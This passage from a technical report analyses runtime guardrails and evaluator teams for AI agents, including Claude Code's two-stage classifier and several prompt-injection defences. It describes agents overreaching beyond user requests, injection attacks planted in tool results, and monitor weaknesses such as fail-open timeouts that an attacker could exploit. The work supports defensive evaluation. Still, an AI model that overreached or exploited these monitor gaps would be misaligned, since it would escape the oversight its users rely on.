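Delays also vary from call to call. As traffic on Uber's test processor rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, the time within which 99% of calls finished rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds. The problem gets worse with several evaluators, because if three independent evaluators each meet a deadline 90% of the time, all three meet it only 73% of the time. The clinic should time the whole system under realistic load, because estimates calculated from its separate parts can be too low. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 14.27 milliseconds for a cascade's computation offline and 41.63 milliseconds for the live cascade on a server, although the live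 version also used a different confidence threshold.

### When an evaluator doesn't answer

An evaluator can time out, hit a usage limit or return a verdict that the program can't read. A guardrail that then releases the output *fails open*, and one that blocks the output *fails closed*.

LiteLLM's judge fails open. If the judge call fails or the verdict is unreadable, the gateway logs a warning and returns the reply to the user. It doesn't retry the call or switch to another model. This protects users from judge outages, but someone who only sees that replies are arriving might not notice that the check has stopped working.

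Other products have different defaults. A prompt-safety guardrail from Google Cloud blocks when its LLM returns an error. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* integration, which connects the same gateway to an outside service, blocks when it can't reach that service. A guardrail from Fiddler has two settings. It blocks by default if its server is unreachable, but releases the text if one of its internal checks fails or times out. NVIDIA has no single policy for its library and advises users to test timeouts and malformed results.

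Suppose 2% of calls fail at random in the clinic's one-stage check of 10,000 drafts. If the check fails open, it catches about 78 serious errors instead of 80. If it fails closed, it adds 200 flags, of which only two mark real errors, and the positive predictive value drops from 14% to 11%. Failing open seems to do little harm in this example only because the failures are random.

Failed calls may not be spread evenly across inputs. When Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 448 recent references, 151 calls ended in errors, including the calls for all 148 fabricated references. They don't give a cause, but an outage during part of the run might explain it. A guardrail that let references through whenever a call failed would have passed every fabricated one.

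Uber's system rejects inputs above a fixed length, which account for 2.1% of its traffic. A similar limit in a clinic could exclude the longest records. These probably belong to the sickest patients, whose replies most need checking.

If the check doesn't run on a draft that a clinician will read anyway, a sensible default is to show the draft with a prominent note saying so. If a reply would go straight to a patient, or an agent is about to change a record, the guardrail should fail closed, meaning it blocks the reply or the change.

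Panels need a rule for missing votes. Suppose two votes out of three are required to flag a draft, and one evaluator times out. If the program counts the missing vote as "no error", both remaining evaluators have to flag the draft. If it counts the missing vote as a flag, either one can flag the draft alone. The timeout therefore changes the team's sensitivity and specificity, even though the voting rule looks the same.

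### Escalating uncertain cases

A cascade can also use the evaluator's confidence to decide which cases to escalate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict. The system accepts the most probable verdict if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge. This works only if the cheap judge has lower confidence when it is wrong. In a test with supplied labels, a randomly chosen wrong verdict had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 76% of the time (chance is 50%). Checking a reply to a patient is more like judging prose without a reference answer, a harder task on which every LLM judge in the comparison performed close to chance but still had high confidence.

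Le and colleagues' judges state their confidence as high, medium or low, and a program turns the verdict and confidence into a score:

| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "Attack" | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program follows the judge's verdict. At 0.3, it also flags cases that the judge called safe with low confidence. The scores rank cases but aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of an attack.

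The clinic has to compare confidence levels with human labels to find out what they mean, which is called *calibration*. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. The gap also depends on the model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini had the lowest false-alarm rate of the LLMs. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

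The clinic should calibrate flagged and unflagged drafts separately. When only 1% of drafts have a serious error, an evaluator that passes everything with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors. Suppose physicians label 500 drafts that the evaluator passed with high confidence and find serious errors in two. The rate is 0.4%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, so the clinic can't be sure that these drafts are safer than average. Adding evaluators doesn't solve this, since each one needs labels too. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore recommends adding a judge only if there are enough labels to calibrate and validate the larger panel.

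Disagreement between repeated runs is another possible measure of confidence. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) built a team that decides whether chatbot responses about self-harm are safe. A "worker" agent labels each response one, three or five times. If most of the labels are "safe", the response passes. Otherwise, it can go to agents that assess risk and legal compliance, and then to a person if those agents remain uncertain.

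On 112 responses, a single agent sent an average of 17.2 to a person, while the team sent an average of 0.2 with one vote and 4.2 with five. The team's accuracy was 84% to 88%, compared with 70% for the single agent, but these figures appear to count cases sent to a person as wrong. Among the cases each system decided itself, the single agent was right about 82% of the time and the one-vote team about 88%.

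The team also passed slightly more unsafe responses than the single agent, an average of 1.0 with one vote and 0.6 with three or five, compared with 0.2. The difference could be due to chance. With three or five votes, nearly all the unsafe responses that passed had received both "safe" and "unsafe" votes. Escalating every split vote would have caught most of them but required more reviews. The reported time rose from 12.3 seconds with one vote to 83.6 with five. Joshi and Rudow don't specify whether these times are per response or for the whole test.

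Staff time limits how many cases the clinic can escalate. If a review takes two minutes, the 575 flags from the one-stage check would take about 19 hours, and the 122 from the cascade about four. A threshold that sends staff more flags than they can read carefully may catch fewer errors than a stricter one.

### Turning the check on

Uber first runs a new policy in *shadow mode*, in which the guardrail checks a sample of live traffic but can't block anything. The company then enforces the policy on a small share of traffic before extending it, and restores the previous version if something goes wrong. A clinic could also start in shadow mode, using a few weeks to measure delays, failures and the share of drafts flagged, without false alarms holding up any replies. Physicians would still have to label some of these drafts to find out which flags are right.

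Monitoring has to continue afterwards, even if the clinic changes nothing. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 through the same third-party service in May and September 2026, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. They attribute such changes to drift in the hosted service. A clinic might first notice this when the number of flags jumps. NVIDIA warns that such a jump could equally come from a change in the traffic or the configuration, so somebody has to read a sample of the flagged drafts to find the cause.

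## Measured results of runtime checks

Of the systems compared here, only the check built into the coding agent Claude Code has results from live traffic. The others ran on scenarios drawn from patient records, on test tasks or on collections of known attacks. Some of them are single models or sets of fixed rules rather than evaluator teams, but they help show what a second evaluator would have to improve on.

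### Claude Code's two-stage check

Claude Code runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. It originally required approval before each step, and users approved 93% of the requests. In "auto mode", a classifier makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and gives error rates.

File reads and edits to the project's own files skip the classifier. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through it. The classifier is a cascade of two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first call outputs a single yes-or-no token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second call receives the same material and reasons before deciding.

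When the second call blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block. Anthropic publishes figures only for the decision to block and doesn't report how often the classifier applies the right rule or gives a sound reason.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
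|---|---|---|---|
| First call alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both calls | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions come from Anthropic employees' use of Claude. The 52 overreaching actions are real cases in which Claude went beyond what an employee had asked, and somebody refused the action or reported it later.

The second call removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct flags, close to the rates in the previous section's hypothetical cascade. If one in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, about 1% of the first call's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of the flags the second call kept.

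The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Nine misses out of 52 is 17%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The 6.6% miss rate may be an average over several runs, since three misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. With three or four misses, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 18%.

These intervals overlap, but the direction of the change is clear because the second call can't catch anything the first missed. The size of the increase is based on only five or six actions. The 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed, and subtler overreach may be harder for the classifier to catch too.

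Anthropic doesn't report how well the reasoning call would perform if it checked every action by itself, but the table can be used to estimate limits, assuming the call's verdicts stayed the same. The reasoning call would miss between 10% and 17% of the overreaching actions, because the cascade's misses combine mistakes from both calls. Its false-alarm rate would be at least 0.4%. The cascade saves computation and may reduce false alarms, but under this assumption it can't catch more overreaching actions than the reasoning call would alone.

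In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt haven't fixed this without causing worse problems elsewhere.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and adding that text worsened results on the overreach test. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A clinic could likewise give its evaluators the patient's message and the draft, without any reasoning by the model that wrote it.

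At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an error-free run of 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. Claude Code lets the agent try something else after a block. It stops the agent and brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so a typical false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic gives no figure for the delay that either call adds.

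### The same commands, checked by people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

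The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89.0%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the human testers or auto mode's classifier rejected would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of those it allowed. They also became less careful as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

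Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product, and the design favours the classifier in several ways. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. The comparison includes no false-alarm rate, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands were also obvious, and probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. If so, the classifier had few chances to misread a request as permission, which was its usual mistake on real actions.

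Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the study used. If it used only a few dozen, the classifier faced far fewer than 1,053 separate tests, and the 89% is less precise than it looks.

The comparison is still useful for systems whose users approve requests out of habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the August post, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

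### Live sessions and outside attacks

The August post also examines real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that an automated safety system had flagged and that came from users who allow Anthropic to analyse their data. A model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

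Of these results, this one comes closest to a measured effect in use, but it is weak evidence of cause. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm falls even if the number doesn't. Anthropic does not report checking the model's ratings against human ratings.

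Business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. This productivity result has the same limitation, because users who adopt a new mode may differ from other users in other ways.

Two outside companies attacked the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

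Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the check, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the check had very few attacks left to stop.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent. With full access and no review, 19.0% of the attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded (137 of 720). Switching on Codex's automatic review lowered this to 5.8% (42 of 720), a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review, which could change the result.

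### Clinical rules, with and without a handoff

The study closest to the clinic's situation uses fixed rules rather than LLM evaluators. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, put five checks between a clinical LLM and its user. The checks cover the output's format and completeness, the model's use of tools, whether it stays within its authority, and whether its output stays consistent when irrelevant details change. If an output fails, the system prompts the model to repair it.

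The researchers ran the system with and without a *handoff*, in which the system withholds any output it can't repair and a clinician takes over. Without a handoff, the output reaches the user anyway. They tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios, one synthetic and one based on hospital records, and counted how often an output that broke the rules got through.

With a handoff, the rate was at most 6% for every model. Without one, it ranged from 0% to 50%, mainly because some models could repair their mistakes and others couldn't. Repairs succeeded 75% to 96% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but less than 10% for the small Qwen 7B, which often broke the required format.

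A low violation rate can also depend on a lot of work by clinicians. In a larger test on 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both had a violation rate of 0.0% with a handoff. The system passed 98% of the larger model's outputs to the user but only about 36% of the smaller one's, so clinicians would have had to handle nearly two-thirds of the smaller model's cases. Without a handoff, the violation rate was 2.4% for the larger model and about 65% for the smaller one.

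The near-zero rates mostly measure whether outputs satisfy the system's own rules, not whether they are clinically sound. An emergency physician therefore reviewed 50 of the larger model's cases without knowing what the system had decided. The physician rated five of the 30 allowed outputs (95% interval 7% to 34%) as potentially harmful, and two of those as potentially catastrophic. All five contained errors of clinical reasoning, such as misreading a laboratory result, which the rules weren't designed to catch.

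The system intercepted 20 outputs and replaced each with a message to consult a provider. The physician considered none of these messages harmful, but all of them lacked critical information. For the man with the swollen calf, such a message would be true but would not tell him that he needs to be seen today, so blocking a reply is safe only if someone follows up in time.

An LLM team might catch some of the reasoning errors that the rules miss, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one. They tried adding a critic to route cases before the main checks. It ranked cases only modestly better than chance and brought no benefit once the repair prompts were more structured.

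### Feedback that helps an agent recover

A check can improve results as well as prevent harm if the model uses the feedback to correct itself. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured this on agents working with real tools, but the study injected most of the failures, such as corrupted tool results, endless loops and drift away from the goal.

It compares three kinds of check. The first is a statistical monitor that learns the pattern of healthy runs and flags any run that departs from it. The second is a set of fixed checks that recalculate the agent's final total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. The third is a single LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

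| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 55% | 5% |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| The same, plus confirming required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The judge's figures come from a separate set of 161 prompts, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. The fixed checks did almost as well on 120 later runs, catching 93% of failures with no false alarms among 64 healthy runs. But these checks work only when an ordinary program can recalculate the answer, which isn't possible for most replies to patients.

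The monitor and the judge caught different failures. In one set of runs, the judge caught all the cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted content, while the monitor caught all the corrupted cases. Pairing an LLM with a non-LLM check may therefore avoid many of the errors shared by the LLM judges in Kohli's panel.

The monitor took less than a millisecond per step. When Dubey trained it on one model's runs and applied it to another's, it did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Retraining it on the second model's healthy runs restored its performance.

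To repair a flagged run, the system returned it to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the failures and raised the share of successful runs from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Retrying alone rescued 16% of the failures, which would have raised success to about 60%, so about 14 of the 21 percentage points gained came from something other than retrying.

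The most effective feedback named the failed check without giving corrected values. This is encouraging for error classification, since a label may be enough to guide a repair. However, the result comes from only one study, on tasks where the agent could look up the answers again.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of evaluators. Before an agent uses a tool, three calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 run in parallel. One checks the arguments the agent is about to send, one looks for required steps it has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or repeated steps. If any of them finds a problem, the agent receives their combined feedback and tries again, up to twice. If a problem remains after that, the system blocks the step and alerts a person. The team thus gives a broad error type and an explanation as well as a verdict.

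The benchmark has 580 office tasks, such as arranging meetings and answering customers, with simulated tool results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 of them without the team. With the team, it completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed and failed two it had completed, which raised its success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Adding safety instructions to the agent's own prompt hardly helped Opus. Across six models, the team raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while the instructions changed them by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

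Chance doesn't explain this gain. If the team had no effect, random variation between runs should have turned about as many failures into successes as successes into failures, but the counts were 30 and two. It is less clear how much the content of the feedback contributed, because the agent also got extra attempts, and Naik and colleagues had no control in which it could retry without an explanation, as in Dubey's study.

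The scoring may also be biased, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the tasks, ran the three checks and judged the results. If the model is wrong about how a task should be done, its feedback could steer the agent towards the same mistake, and its scoring could then reward that mistake. People agreed with its scoring on 56 of 60 sampled cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

The 20% recovery rate doesn't measure the team's sensitivity, because the agent may have failed again after a correct objection. The main results omit the number of failures the team flagged and the delay its checks added. A step that exhausts its retries would take up to nine judge calls. No experiment gives a single judge all three instructions, so the benefit of dividing the work is unknown.

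### Specialists chosen by event

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues at Oracle, 2026) runs only the checks relevant to what is happening. It uses three specialists, all based on Gemma 4. One checks users' messages for attempts to manipulate the agent, one checks tool results for hidden instructions, and one checks whether an action that changes something matches what the user wanted.

A second layer covers messages between agents, using fixed rules about who may contact whom and LLM checks of whether a message fits the sender's and receiver's roles. When checks disagree, the system applies the strictest verdict, as under the any-flag rule. It can allow the event, send feedback, ask the user for confirmation, or block the event. Each specialist also returns a short reason, which the researchers didn't score.

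The researchers tested the system on 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks from six benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.1% to 4.8%, and the completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. Results with two other agent models were similar. Only two of eight rival defences kept the completion rate within the range the researchers had set as acceptable, and at least 22% of attacks succeeded against each of those two. With ToolSafe, a single guard model, only 10.6% of attacks succeeded, but the completion rate on harmless tasks fell to 40.5%.

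Removing parts of the system gives an idea of where the protection comes from.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% |
| Role checks | 21.7% |
| Specialists | 7.8% |
| Specialists and role checks | 5.1% |
| Everything | 4.8% |

The specialists account for most of the effect, and much of that comes from one of them on one benchmark, OverThink, which hides irrelevant puzzles in retrieved documents so that the agent wastes effort on them. OverThink supplies 35% of the attacks. The specialist for tool results, working alone, cut their success rate from 34.5% to zero, which accounts for about 54% of the total reduction. A much simpler defence, marking retrieved text as untrusted data, cut it to 0.7%. On the other five benchmarks together, the success rate still fell from 23.0% to 7.5%.

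The role checks helped with cases that the specialists couldn't recognise as attacks. In one case, someone claiming to be a director turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The specialists allowed it because nothing in the wording was suspicious, but a role check blocked it. Such checks depend on good written policies. For one privacy benchmark, the policies listed exactly which fields each task could and couldn't share, and a clinic would have to write that list itself.

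Kachuee and colleagues measured task completion only on harmless tasks. In one of their examples, the system blocked a message containing both a legitimate request and an attack, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate request unfulfilled. They report no delay per event, but they set a 45-second limit, after which the system fails open. An attacker who could slow the checks down might exploit this.

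### Deciding when to stop a run

In *PROACT-Agent*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one small model to identify when an agent's run becomes unsafe. Several LLMs labelled the training data and another settled their disagreements, but the small model works alone at runtime. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, for an unsafe run, a reason.

The model reads the whole run so far each time a tool returns a result, before the agent decides what to do next. It can therefore detect danger that builds up over several steps, but each check comes after the action that produced the result and can't undo it.

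Stopping a run at the right moment is a stricter test than labelling the whole run, because an early alarm interrupts harmless work. On data from sources not used in its training, the model stopped 90.6% of unsafe runs at exactly the labelled point, compared with 58.0% and 60.4% for two existing guard models. However, LLMs produced the labels, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't systematically tested whether people would choose the same stopping points. The model may partly have learned the labelling patterns of its teacher models, which would give it an advantage over guards trained on other labels.

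A separate test that doesn't depend on those labels ran an agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with hidden attacks. Of 10,439 attacks, 2,173 (20.8%) succeeded without the guard and 42 (0.4%) with it. The researchers excluded attacks that aim only to stop the agent from finishing, because the guard ends a run whenever it finds a problem, which would achieve the attacker's goal.

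The same feature makes false alarms disruptive. The guard stopped seven of 97 clean runs, or 7.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 14%. If one run in 100 contained an attack, the guard would stop about seven clean runs for every attacked one. Claude Code's classifier has a false alarm rate of 0.4%, but that rate is per action, so the two aren't directly comparable. The agent can usually continue after a false alarm from that classifier.

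The guard's median response time was 474 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and 95% of calls finished within 976 milliseconds. For inputs above 4,000 tokens, the median rose to about 900 milliseconds. A version with 1.7 billion parameters was faster, at 403 milliseconds overall and 575 on the longer inputs. These delays are acceptable for most agents, but they recur at every step.

### Which results have which kind of evidence

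The table compares the six systems. A dash means that the main results don't include the item.

| System | Design | Human reference labels | Live traffic | Measured delay | Comparison with a single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Cascade, one model | 52 actions that people refused or reported | Yes | – | First call alone, but not the reasoning call alone |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed rules with repair | One physician, 50 outputs | No | – | – |
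| Dubey | Statistical monitor and fixed checks | Mostly known, injected faults | No | Under 1 ms per step (monitor) | Yes, on a separate set |
| Naik and colleagues | Team of three parallel checks | 60 cases, to test the scoring | No | – | – |
| Kachuee and colleagues | Team of specialists, plus fixed rules | Benchmark scoring | No | – | Other guard models, but not one Gemma judge with all the instructions |
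| Jia and colleagues | Single judge | None for the stopping points | No | 474 ms (median) | Other single guard models |

None of the six has an entry in every column needed to decide whether a team is worth its cost. An experiment to settle this would run a team and a single judge on the same live traffic, with the same information and a similar budget, and have people label a sample of the outputs that each one flagged and passed. People would also need to assess the error types and justifications, which none of the main results score against human judgement.
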